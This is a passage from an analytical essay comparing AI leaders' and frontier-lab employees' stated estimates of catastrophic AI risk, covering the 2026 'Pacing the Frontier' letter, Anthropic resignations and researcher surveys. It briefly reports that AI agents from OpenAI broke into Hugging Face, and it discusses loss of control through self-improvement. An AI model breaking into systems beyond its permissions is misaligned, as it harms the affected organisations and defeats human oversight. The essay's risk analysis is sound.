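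If a self-improving system has a share s of the world's computing power and uses it m times as efficiently as everybody else, it outweighs the rest when s × m is greater than 1 − s, or when s is greater than 1/(1 + m). With his own figure of 100 for m, the threshold is just under 1%. A laboratory that owns a tenth of the world's computing power and follows Zuckerberg's principle by giving 80% of it to the public would have 2% of the world's total left for its self-improving system. At 100 times the efficiency, that 2% would be worth about twice as much as all the other computing power in the world. The laboratory could therefore follow the principle and still produce the outcome it is meant to prevent.

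The result would change if rivals copied the improvements quickly, and Zuckerberg believes that they copy innovations within months. If rivals are always two months behind and efficiency doubles every month, the leader's advantage stays at a factor of 4, and the same 2% of computing power is equivalent to less than a tenth of the rest. If efficiency grows tenfold every month, a two-month lead gives the full factor of 100. So his theory depends on self-improvement being slow compared with copying. He does not argue for that in the essay, and nobody yet knows whether it is true.

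Zuckerberg writes that if a self-improving system shows any sign of harmful behaviour, the laboratories "should coordinate and adjust appropriately". But in September, when other chief executives proposed to coordinate, he told the journalist Joanna Stern that the industry didn't need to, and that each laboratory should "take the time that you need internally" (Stern, 2026, *Exclusive Mark Zuckerberg interview*). The two positions are compatible if he thinks the agents that broke into Hugging Face weren't improving themselves and so didn't meet his condition. But he leaves each laboratory to decide what would meet that condition.

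Zuckerberg does claim some restraint, saying Meta held back its Muse agent for several months to make it safe and secure. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) quotes his post: "We didn’t call for everyone else to do this before we would". In the same post, he urged companies to spend most of their computing power on serving people "rather than racing towards recursive self-improvement". He sounds more cautious on this point than OpenAI, which is trying to automate its own research. Not everyone at Meta shares his view. Dawn Song, its vice president of AI research, signed a staff letter that July in favour of a framework for slowing development.

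### Why would anyone who expects disaster build it?

Zuckerberg's question about people who rush to build what they fear deserves an answer from anyone who puts a high probability on AI catastrophe. Someone who really expected catastrophe would seem to have every reason to stop, so a person who keeps building appears to be either insincere about the prediction or reckless.

Amodei's answer, given in the previous section, is that others would build the technology anyway, and less carefully. Zuckerberg can hardly reject that answer, because he gives a version of it himself. He writes that if laboratories building AI for companies and governments take the lead, power will shift toward large institutions, and that Meta must therefore be among the leaders. Like Amodei, he is building a technology he considers dangerous in the wrong hands in order to keep it out of them, though the two disagree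 about who should not control it.

Platformer's column lists three ways his proposals would also help Meta, which are faster construction of data centres, protection for distillation, and fewer limits on training data. The list is accurate, and readers should check his reasoning carefully because of it, but it doesn't show that the reasoning is wrong. Likewise, Anthropic's interest in selling a "safe" product doesn't show that its warnings are false.

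### Jensen Huang and Yann LeCun

Two other prominent sceptics do not run frontier laboratories. Jensen Huang is chief executive of Nvidia, which makes the chips that most of the industry uses to train and run its models, but he does not choose which models get built. His optimism matches President Trump's. In September 2026 he said there was "a 0% chance" that 2030 would be the end of the world. He also called concerns about AI safety legitimate and said companies should go "as fast as we can, but not faster than we should" (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*).

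That 0% covers only about four years, though it is sometimes quoted as Huang's p(doom). A person could agree with him about 2030 and still think catastrophe likely by 2040. He thinks engineers should handle safety by putting more resources into testing and verification, and he wants courts to hold companies to existing law before anyone writes new rules. He also claims that the people raising the alarm are really "asking to be relieved of the laws we do have". That claim seems to conflict with Amodei's proposal to let the government block a model, which would add a law. Huang may have in mind antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, such as an agreement to slow down together.

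Huang's attack on the estimates themselves is stronger. When the podcaster Ezra Klein asked him about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance of societal collapse at 10–20%, Huang replied that the figure was "not grounded on science" and was not scientific just because a scientist gave it. Hinton more or less agrees. He had called such numbers a "wild guess" a month earlier, as Scribner (2026) points out in *Enough predictions*. But if there is too little evidence to support 10%, there is also too little to support a figure near zero.

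He added that the doomers' track record is "literally horrible". Their nearer-term predictions should count against them when they fail, but their central forecast, extinction, is different because nobody would be left to record that it was correct. He also argues that the warnings do harm now, for example by frightening young people away from college. People who publish such numbers seldom discuss that harm.

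Huang suspects that people who warn about AI risk have "ulterior reasons". The quarrel goes back at least to 2025, when Amodei responded to the charge that he thought only he could build AI safely and therefore wanted to control the industry. He called it an "outrageous lie". *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (Lichtenberg, 2025) attributes the charge to people including Huang, and quotes Nvidia accusing Amodei of lobbying for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies. Huang's motives are also open to question, because Nvidia, the most valuable company in the world, would sell fewer chips in a slowdown.

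Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and now at the start-up AMI Labs, rejects the idea of an existential threat from AI on technical grounds. In 2024 he called it "complete B.S." and said that before worrying about superintelligence, people should have "the beginning of a hint of a design" for something smarter than a house cat. A cat can find its way around an unfamiliar room and plan a jump. LeCun considers these abilities basic to intelligence, and systems trained mainly on text did not have them. If he is right, the AI that frontier developers are building will not lead to superintelligence, and designing safety measures for superintelligence now would be premature.

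AI systems have done advanced mathematics since LeCun compared them with cats, though he could answer that mathematics was never his test. But the comparison with animals may be the wrong one for judging catastrophic risk. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so without a cat's understanding of the physical world, and a system that is very good with software could still do enormous damage even if it handled physical objects badly. His remarks also predate those agents by two years, so they are weak evidence of what he thinks today.

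### The Chinese developers

DeepSeek's founder and chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, rarely speaks in public. The Future of Life Institute found in mid-2025 that neither he nor the company discussed extreme risks. It also cited a Reuters report that Beijing had told DeepSeek "not to engage with the media without approval", which gives Liang a good reason to stay silent whatever he believes.

Others at the company said a little more in public later that year. In September its head of AI governance spoke about ethical guardrails at an open-source conference. Then Chen Deli, a DeepSeek researcher, told a state-backed technology conference that he was optimistic about AI but pessimistic about its effect on society, because it would eventually free people from work altogether and "shake society to its core". His forecast concerns employment and social order rather than extinction or loss of control.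 It is also one researcher's opinion, although his giving it at a state-backed conference strongly suggests that the subject was not forbidden.

Alibaba's leaders rarely discuss the subject in public, according to the same record. The institute did not assess Moonshot AI, whose leaders also have no known estimate of the risk.

The corporate communications of Z.ai, another Chinese developer, don't mention extreme risks, which gives a misleading impression of its leaders' views. Its chief scientist, Tang Jie, and its chief executive, Zhang Peng, have both acknowledged a need to prepare for existential risks and to align superintelligent systems. In October 2025 Zhang also signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence for now, a stronger measure than any Amodei has endorsed.

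We can infer less from a leader's silence about risk if a worried leader would be unlikely to speak. Suppose we start by giving a leader a 50% chance of being unworried. In a country where 60% of worried leaders would say so and 10% of unworried ones would raise the subject anyway, silence raises that chance to 69%. Where officials control access to the media, perhaps 5% of worried leaders and 1% of unworried ones would speak, and silence raises the chance only to 51%. These inputs are guesses, but any plausible set for China gives a similar answer. The risk estimates of the people who run DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and Moonshot are unknown, so a ranking should leave their places blank.

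## What staff at each company say

Investors, customers and regulators listen to what chief executives say, and several chief executives have never given an estimate of catastrophic risk. Their employees have said much more publicly. On July 28, 2026, 1,134 people at frontier AI companies published a joint request to the US government, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Six weeks later, three Anthropic researchers, one of whom had just resigned, wrote publicly that AI could kill everyone.

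### What the July letter asked for

The signers say that leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If that happens, the signers see a real risk that AI will improve faster than anyone can understand or control it, and society may then need "the option to buy time". But every company and country faces pressure from competitors not to slow down alone, and nobody yet has the means to slow the whole frontier at once. The signers therefore ask the US government to back international work on "the technical and governance tools" that would let the world slow automated AI development.

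They don't specify what those tools would be, but some offered ideas in personal comments below the text. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted developers to disclose more about their training runs and the models they use internally, and countries to be able to verify that others were keeping an agreement. His colleague Brandon Houghton warned that rules covering only public models would push the strongest capabilities into private systems that outsiders can't examine. Lauren Deason, an engineer at Meta, signed but wanted "much more clarity" about what pacing means.

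The letter's signers did not ask for a slowdown now. Dawn Song of Meta called deliberate pacing "a heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure" that the world may never need, and signed because she thought nobody could design it well during a crisis. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said "they don’t want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

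The letter also does not mention extinction or give any probability. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of superintelligence, thought it far too gentle. Its opening sentence concedes that a good future "is not guaranteed", which Soares called a mild way to describe a dispute between experts who put the chance of destroying civilization at 2–20% and experts who put it above 90%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, replied that the wording was deliberately ambiguous so that people who disagree about the size of the danger could all sign.

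That ambiguity helped attract more than a thousand signatures, but it also makes a signature a poor guide to how likely the signer thinks a catastrophe is. Someone who puts the risk at 1% could sign because the tools seem an easy precaution, while someone who puts it at 50% could refuse because they don't trust governments with such power.

### Who signed

The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list, also titled *Pacing the Frontier*, at the end of the first day. Andrew Trask, an AI researcher, calculated the share of each company's staff that had signed by that evening, and Mowshowitz reprinted his figures.

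| Company | Signatures in the saved copy | Trask's share of headcount | Some of the senior signers | Company endorsement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 533 | 9.8% | Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark | yes |
| OpenAI | 330 | 3.3% | Jakub Pachocki, Mark Chen | yes |
| Google, including DeepMind | 191 | 1.9% | Jasjeet Sekhon, Anca Dragan | none reported |
| Meta | 62 | no figure | Shengjia Zhao, Dawn Song, Summer Yue | none reported |
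| xAI | 0 | no figure | none | none reported |

The other 18 signers worked elsewhere, several of them at Thinking Machines, a start-up. Its chief scientist, John Schulman, heads the list. Willison (2026) noted in *Open letters about AI development* that by August 2 there were 1,324 signers, including Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence. SmarterX, a company that teaches businesses about AI, also names Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, as a signer.

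Altman and Hassabis are missing from the first-day list. But Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI endorsed the petition cautiously, saying the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Anthropic backed it more directly and cited its own research on AI that improves itself.

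Trask took his headcounts from LinkedIn, which showed 5,567 people at Anthropic, 10,473 at OpenAI and 10,219 at Google DeepMind. Those counts omit employees without a profile and include former employees who haven't updated theirs. To count signers, he searched the letter's web page for each company's name, so he may have double-counted anyone who also left a comment. The Google signers include people from Google Cloud and the hardware teams, but the headcount appears to cover only DeepMind, so DeepMind's real share is probably below 1.9%.

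These errors are unlikely to change the order. For Anthropic's share to fall to OpenAI's, Anthropic would need nearly three times as many employees as LinkedIn shows. But a higher share of signatures needn't mean that staff are proportionally more worried. An Anthropic employee who signed was publicly agreeing with the chief executive and at least four other co-founders, while a Meta employee who signed was publicly disagreeing with the chief executive. Mowshowitz also thought the organisers had concentrated on senior people, so many who didn't sign may never have had the chance to consider it. Across the industry, 267 of the 1,134 signers withheld their names, which suggests that some saw a risk in signing even where their employer approved.

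xAI is the odd case. The first-day list has no signer from xAI or its parent SpaceX, even among the anonymous names, which appear with their employers. Musk's usual estimate of the risk is among the highest from any chief executive, so if staff simply shared their leader's view, xAI should have produced plenty of signatures. There may have been few people left to ask. Half of its founders had gone by February 2026, including Jimmy Ba, who led research and safety, as Nolan (2026) reported in *X-odus*. The absence could also reflect fear of the employer or a lack of contact with the organisers, and nothing public distinguishes these explanations.

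Some critics thought the request was insincere. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists this objection along with two others, that China would not wait and that large companies would use the rules to keep out competitors. Sinofsky's objection is fair to raise with Amodei, who can order Anthropic to stop training, although it has little force against an ordinary engineer, who can resign but can't halt a training run.

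One of those engineers, Robert O'Callahan of Google, suspected that the talk of hidden motives came partly from fear, because it would be disturbing if people really believed the situation was this serious. O'Callahan (2026) wrote on his blog, *Eyes Above The Waves*, "Well, we do and it is disturbing." He also thought the Chinese government had as much to lose as anyone, and that a deal with it would be very difficult but worth trying.

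### Meta's chief scientist and its chief executive

Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta's AI laboratory, signed with a comment that frontier developers were "very close" to AI that exceeds the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. He expected "unprecedented social and safety risks". On the same day, the Wall Street Journal published *The AI Future Is for Everyone* (2026), an editorial by his chief executive, Zuckerberg, two weeks before the longer essay on the same theme.

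Zuckerberg assumed that superintelligence would exist and wrote that the question of the age was "who will have access to it", according to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026). The Next Web reports that he called rival laboratories' discourse "overwhelmingly filled with doom" that day, and told the New York Times that controlling AI tightly would mean "abandoning our values".

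Zhao and Zuckerberg agree that the technology is close, and someone could consistently want both wide access to AI and a way to slow it down. They differ over what to prepare for. Zhao wants governments to have a way to slow AI ready before the danger is obvious. Zuckerberg mainly fears concentrated power, which a system for pacing AI might create. Some signers shared this fear. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines wrote that many slowdown proposals concentrate power, and he signed in the hope that starting early would produce a better one.

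### A stronger request in 2025

Nine months earlier, in October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a much more demanding statement. It called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably. More than 50,000 people signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter.

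Hardly any of the signers worked at frontier developers. The Future of Life Institute counted six current staff at Anthropic, five at Google DeepMind and four at OpenAI, none of them in leadership. It found no signers at Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. Zhang Peng of Z.ai was the only company head who signed.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supplied 15 signers in 2025 and 1,054 on the first day of the 2026 letter, about 70 times as many. The 2026 letter made a far milder request, two of the companies endorsed it, and it came a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Any of these could account for much of the increase, so the counts don't measure how much staff concern changed.

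The 2025 numbers are too small to rank the three companies. Anthropic's staff may be unusually worried, but only six of them publicly supported prohibiting everyone, including Anthropic, from building superintelligence for now.

### Coxon, Hubinger and Marks

Jacob Coxon, who had signed the July letter, offered an explanation for this when he resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. He had worked since July 2023 on pretraining, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that at OpenAI "many have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought people at Anthropic understood the stakes well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly.

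Coxon's full wording, quoted in TechSpot (2026), applies the criticism to "many" of OpenAI's staff. Nolan (2026), *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, omits that word and applies it to the staff in general. Coxon's wording allows for exceptions, such as the hundreds of OpenAI employees who signed the July letter and Pachocki, who wrote two days before the resignation that racing ahead at all costs seems "absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes", as Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

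Coxon is a valuable witness because few people can compare the two companies from the inside. But he spent only four months at Anthropic, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and he said he had not seen it compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He was worried about what would come next, saying "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". Nearly all of his knowledge of OpenAI dates from before the Hugging Face break-in, which Altman described as the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", so opinion at OpenAI may have shifted after Coxon left.

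He probably wasn't trying to raise Anthropic's value. He left two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested, though he still owned shares in OpenAI.

Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe" AI could wipe out humanity. His own estimate was above 10% within a decade, so he may believe the chance is much higher than that. In a 2022 survey, the typical machine-learning researcher gave half that figure, 5%, for extinction or something similarly severe, with no ten-year limit.

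Hubinger was more specific than Coxon about the source of the danger. He thinks current models pose little risk and worries about superintelligence that emerges when AI improves itself. He believes Anthropic "is trying its best" but has no plan yet for aligning such a system and is "not clearly on track" to find one. He stayed at a company he thinks could help cause extinction, presumably because he expects to make that less likely by working there.

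Samuel Marks, who leads research at Anthropic on how people can oversee advanced AI, gave no number. Writing in a personal capacity, he said that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, perhaps "in the next few years". He said companies carry on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He added that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" and no reliable way to align the systems. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that a third colleague, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

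Hubinger, Marks and Benton all work on safety, and people who fear AI are more likely to choose that work. They also spoke up in reply to a post they agreed with. Their statements show that some senior researchers at Anthropic are seriously afraid, but not how common that fear is among the company's several thousand employees. Coxon is better evidence of how widespread it is, since he was training models rather than studying their dangers. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, had also signed the July letter. He wrote that models were doing more of his team's work every month and that a rapid acceleration "might be dangerous for society".

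"In general, the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are," Marks wrote in a passage that Axios quoted. If that holds across the industry, the people who approve training runs are more worried than the people who carry them out. The July letter fits the claim, because the best-known people signed it at a much higher rate than staff overall. But the organisers seem to have approached well-known people first, and a co-founder risks less by signing than a new recruit does. The claim also doesn't hold at the top of Meta, where the most senior person is the least alarmed.

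### Do worried people gather at one company?

Some people who fear AI have moved to a developer that takes the danger more seriously. Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI to start a company they presented as more responsible (Huamani, 2026). Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, writing that its safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and the July list shows him as an Anthropic employee.

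Such moves can separate companies without anyone changing their mind. Imagine two developers with 1,000 employees each. At both, 200 people put the risk of catastrophe at 30% and 800 put it at 5%, for an average of 10%. Now 100 of the worried employees at the first company leave for the second:

| | Worried staff | Other staff | Average estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both companies before the move | 200 each | 800 each | 10% |
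| First company afterwards | 100 | 800 | 7.8% |
| Second company afterwards | 300 | 800 | 11.8% |

The average across both companies is still 10%, but they now differ by four percentage points. If staff influence their company's decisions, this makes matters worse under the unilateralist's curse, because the lowest estimate in the industry has fallen. The company that lost its worried employees has also lost the people most likely to object to a dangerous release.

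Anthropic has also lost staff who were worried about the risk. Mrinank Sharma resigned from its safeguards team in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril", and Coxon left seven months later. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risk. When worried people leave frontier development altogether, the average estimate of risk falls among the staff who remain at the companies they left. Coxon asked researchers to consider whether to keep their heads down or "call for different conditions". If only the people who agreed with him quit, the remaining staff at Anthropic would be less worried on average.

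Many moves between AI companies probably have little to do with catastrophic risk. Wayt reports in *The SpaceXAI Exodus* that more than 50 researchers and engineers left xAI after SpaceX took it over, and that Meta and Thinking Machines hired some of them. Those who went to Meta left a chief executive, Musk, who talks of a 20% chance of ruin, for one, Zuckerberg, who complains about talk of doom. They more likely moved because of pay, colleagues, computing power or disputes with management, though they may have had other reasons.

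Employees may also pick up their beliefs at work. Someone who joins Anthropic with no strong opinion will work with people who take the risk of extinction seriously, and may come to agree with them because the arguments are good or because everyone nearby accepts them. Coxon described something like the second case when he told Axios about what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which people could use to justify pressing ahead. So a difference in beliefs between two companies doesn't prove that worried people chose one over the other.

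### Differences within companies

Signers at the same company disagree widely in their comments on the July letter, even though they all supported the same request. They wrote in a personal capacity.

| Company | A calmer signer | A more alarmed signer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Jeremy Hadfield doesn't think the current pace is "yet dangerous" | Elizabeth Edwards-Appell calls building AI smarter than humans, with no known way to control it, "insane and suicidal" |
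| OpenAI | Dylan Moore wants the United States to "maintain its edge" | Micah Carroll thinks the world may soon want "an indefinite ban on AI development" |
| Google | Danny Sawyer warns that careless pacing "could do more harm than good" | Swante Scholz worries that Google is making catastrophe much more likely |
| Meta | Nate Kratzer thinks "the most likely outcomes are good" | Michael Tontchev writes of playing against a superintelligence, "You will just lose" |

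Hadfield's and Edwards-Appell's views are further apart than the official positions of Anthropic and OpenAI, which both endorsed the letter. The table leaves out staff who disliked the letter too much to sign it, so the range of opinion inside each company must be wider than it shows.

Trask's percentages allow a rough estimate of how much employees' levels of worry overlap across the companies. Suppose that worry follows a normal distribution with the same spread at each company, and that everyone above the same level signs. Since 9.8% of Anthropic's staff and 3.3% of OpenAI's signed, the average Anthropic employee would be 0.54 standard deviations more worried than the average OpenAI employee. The gap between Anthropic and Google would be 0.77 standard deviations.

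The differences between companies are real, but their employees' levels of worry overlap a lot. If you picked one person at random from each company, the OpenAI employee would be more worried than the Anthropic employee 35% of the time, and the Google employee would be 29% of the time. About 92% of the variation in worry across the three companies would be among employees of the same company, and 8% would be between companies.

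The calculation assumes that signing was equally easy at every company, which it wasn't. If Amodei's signature encouraged Anthropic staff who were only mildly worried to add theirs, the true gap is smaller and the overlap larger. If Google's share is too high because it includes people outside DeepMind, the gap between Anthropic and DeepMind is larger. Neither correction is likely to reverse the result, but a proper survey of staff at each company would be much better evidence than a petition.

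Employees at each company disagree so much that their average opinion is a poor guide to what the company will do. Zhao and Zuckerberg both work at Meta, but Zuckerberg controls it. Putting Zhao in charge would probably change Meta's position on pacing more than hiring several hundred worried engineers would.

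## Can the stated estimates be compared and believed?

Evan Hubinger may well be more worried than Dario Amodei, even though Hubinger's estimate is "more than 10%" and Amodei's is 25%. Hubinger's figure covers only extinction within ten years, while Amodei's includes lesser disasters and has no end date, so one person could hold both views. Before ranking developers by p(doom), we need to know what each number measures and whether the speaker means it.

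### How the question changes the number

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, puts many forecasting questions to the same group. In 2025 its experts were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 think-tank researchers, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). In May and June 2026 the panel estimated the chance of AI disasters of different sizes, and LEAP's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median answers:

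| Event | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| The same, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | not asked | 62% | not asked |

Slow progress here means AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and rapid progress means it matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical work. A typical member of this panel could truthfully put the chance of an AI disaster at 0.08%, 10% or 62%.

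Estimates with different deadlines are hard to compare. If the danger were the same every year, a 10% risk over ten years would grow to 54% by 2100. But Hubinger mainly fears AI that improves itself into superintelligence. If he expects that crisis within the decade or not at all, his figure for 2100 would be barely higher than his figure for 2036. A short deadline can also leave out most of the risk a researcher expects. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports how 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over the next five years only. A researcher who expects superintelligence in the late 2030s could give low ratings for that period and still have a high p(doom).

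Two people who agree can appear to disagree if one gives a conditional estimate and the other an unconditional one. Suppose a researcher puts the risk of catastrophe at 30% if superintelligence arrives by 2036, and thinks there is a 50% chance that it will. If nothing else could cause the catastrophe, the researcher's unconditional estimate is 0.3 × 0.5, or 15%. A colleague who gives 15% as an unconditional estimate may agree with the researcher on every point.

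People who give the same figure can also disagree. Someone else who says 15% might be 95% sure that superintelligence will arrive by 2036 and put the risk at about 16% if it does. A developer deciding whether to build superintelligence needs the conditional estimate, and these two people's conditional estimates differ by nearly a factor of two.

Geoffrey Hinton has given two numbers for the same risk. In 2024 he said he actually thought the existential threat was more than 50% likely, but that he didn't say so because other people thought it less likely. After taking into account the opinions of everyone he knew, he settled on 10–20%. The campaign page *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from If Anyone Builds It, quotes the higher figure, while Axios quoted only the lower one in September 2026. People have also given the lower figure different meanings when repeating it. *Does AI pose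 an existential risk?*, in The Conversation, presents it as the chance of extinction within three decades, but Ezra Klein described it to Jensen Huang as the chance of societal collapse.

Deferring to others is sensible, and it resembles what Bostrom and colleagues recommend to actors who face the unilateralist's curse, but it also hides disagreement. If two people privately put the risk at 50% and 2%, and each moves halfway toward their average of 26%, they will publish 38% and 14%. The gap has halved, although neither has learned anything new about AI. Averaging the published figures may then count the same opinions several times.

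Some estimates can still be compared. Allowing more time or counting more outcomes cannot lower a probability, so Hubinger must also put the chance of extinction or permanent loss of control by 2100 above 10%.

### Surveys of researchers

AI Impacts, a research group, has repeatedly asked machine-learning researchers about extinction. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reports its October 2023 survey of people who had recently published at six leading venues. The survey received 2,778 replies, a 15% response rate, and each person saw only some of the questions. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked a similar question of the attendees, who were leading figures in AI safety.

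| Who answered | Date | Number | Outcome | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine-learning researchers | 2022 | 149 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 5% |
| Machine-learning researchers | 2022 | 162 | human inability to control AI causes it | 10% |
| Machine-learning researchers | 2023 | 1,321 | AI causes it | 5% |
| Machine-learning researchers | 2023 | 661 | human inability to control AI causes it | 10% |
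| Machine-learning researchers | 2023 | 655 | AI causes it within 100 years | 5% |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | 59 | extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |

The question in the last row did not mention AI, so the 25% covers every cause. LEAP's median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI, assuming rapid progress. At that share, AI would account for about 17 of the 25 percentage points, though safety leaders would probably attribute more to it. Some safety leaders also assigned most of their estimate to disempowerment, and one put the chance of extinction below 10%.

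Most people who attend such a summit have already decided that the risk is serious. The audience at a public event can be even more extreme. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of around 50% at an event on the subject at Harvard, where people answered nearly the same question as the machine-learning researchers. The organisers had added the word "unimpeded" in brackets to the question, which may have raised the answers, but they thought self-selection was also a likely cause.

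In both years of the AI Impacts surveys, the median estimate for extinction caused by losing control of AI was twice the median for extinction caused by AI in any way. It should have been lower, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Each person saw only one version of the question, so nobody contradicted themselves, but naming a cause seems to have made the outcome easier to believe. Grace and colleagues cite a far larger effect from another study, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. The graduates gave much lower estimates after seeing the odds of other rare events.

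Some researchers object to how the 2023 survey asked about extinction. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions assumed a "doomer" perspective. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it because the survey never specified how extinction would happen. Both spoke to Scientific American for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, which also reported that AI Impacts, which ran the survey, has received money from backers of effective altruism, a movement that regards AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Katja Grace, the survey's lead researcher, replied that the question of whether AI researchers worry about existential risk deserves at least one survey.

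AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds well to the separate concern that calmer people quit partway through. It reports that 95% of those who started the survey finished it, and that the median would still be 5% even if the least worried people were the ones who quit. This does not address the 85% who never replied. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face, who ignored her own invitation, suspects that junior people and people keen to make their views heard are more likely to respond.

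Researchers seem much less worried about catastrophic risk when asked about priorities. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a summer 2024 survey of 4,260 AI researchers, which asked what one thing worried them most. About 3% named existential risk and 4% alignment and control, while 11% named malicious use. These answers are compatible with a median p(doom) of 5%, because someone can think extinction has a one-in-twenty chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. The response rate was only 7.6%, so the risk of an unrepresentative sample is even greater than in the AI Impacts survey.

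None of these surveys compares the frontier developers with one another. Grace and colleagues found a median estimate of 5% in both universities and industry, but many of the companies they counted as industry don't build frontier models. In the 2024 survey, researchers at companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed a more relevant group for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. In August and September 2025, they spoke to 25 researchers, including seven who worked at frontier companies, four who used to, and nine academics. The frontier staff regularly discussed AI that improves itself, with encouragement from their leaders, while academics more often doubted that it would lead to explosive progress. But the paper does not report anyone's p(doom) or separate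 the frontier staff's views by company.

A May 2021 survey reported answers by employer. It asked people working on long-term AI risk how likely it was that AI systems not doing what their operators wanted would make the future drastically worse than it could have been. The median answer was 26% among OpenAI respondents and 70% among those at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Only 44 people answered, none named Anthropic or DeepMind as their employer, and the survey predates ChatGPT.

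### Are the warnings a sales pitch?

When Hubinger wrote that AI could kill everyone, Anthropic was weeks away from a planned share sale that could value it at $2 trillion. Many people saw his post as a blunder or as what Axios called "fear marketing", in which warning that a product could end the world advertises how powerful it is. Critics also suspect regulatory capture, the charge that Nvidia made against Amodei.

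Some critics complained instead that Jacob Coxon was too vague. Fortune (2026) quotes the journalist Taylor Lorenz accusing him of "vagueposting", and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News pointing out that he revealed no specific wrongdoing. They are right that he gave outsiders little to investigate, but that has no bearing on whether he believes what he wrote.

Most leaders of technology companies play down the risk of extinction, which they would be less likely to do if talking about it were good for such companies in general. In 2023 Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of AI that matches humans across the board. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018, and when an interviewer asked Zuckerberg in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he chose "more hysterical". Musk is the obvious exception. These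 statements are good evidence against an industry-wide scheme to stoke fear of AI, but a weaker defence of Anthropic, which presents itself as the careful developer and could profit from a fear that would only hurt Amazon.

The theory that AI companies want regulation to keep out competitors also doesn't easily explain some of their behaviour. In 2024 Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed a California bill that would have imposed binding safety rules on AI. Their opposition doesn't rule out this motive for Amodei, who does ask for rules. But the power he wants the government to have would let it block Anthropic's own models.

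Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving, and told Axios that he had nothing left to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Giving up the shares is strong evidence that he is sincere. It is also some evidence of what his colleagues believe, since he was describing their views too.

Some of the warnings came before the companies had products to sell. Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's founding, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In late 2023, when ChatGPT was a commercial success, he said he didn't think everyone was going to go extinct. A cynic could say that fear attracted money and researchers at first, and that reassurance suited the company better once it had customers. If so, the leaders of successful AI companies now have an incentive to reassure people, and those who still warn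 do so despite it.

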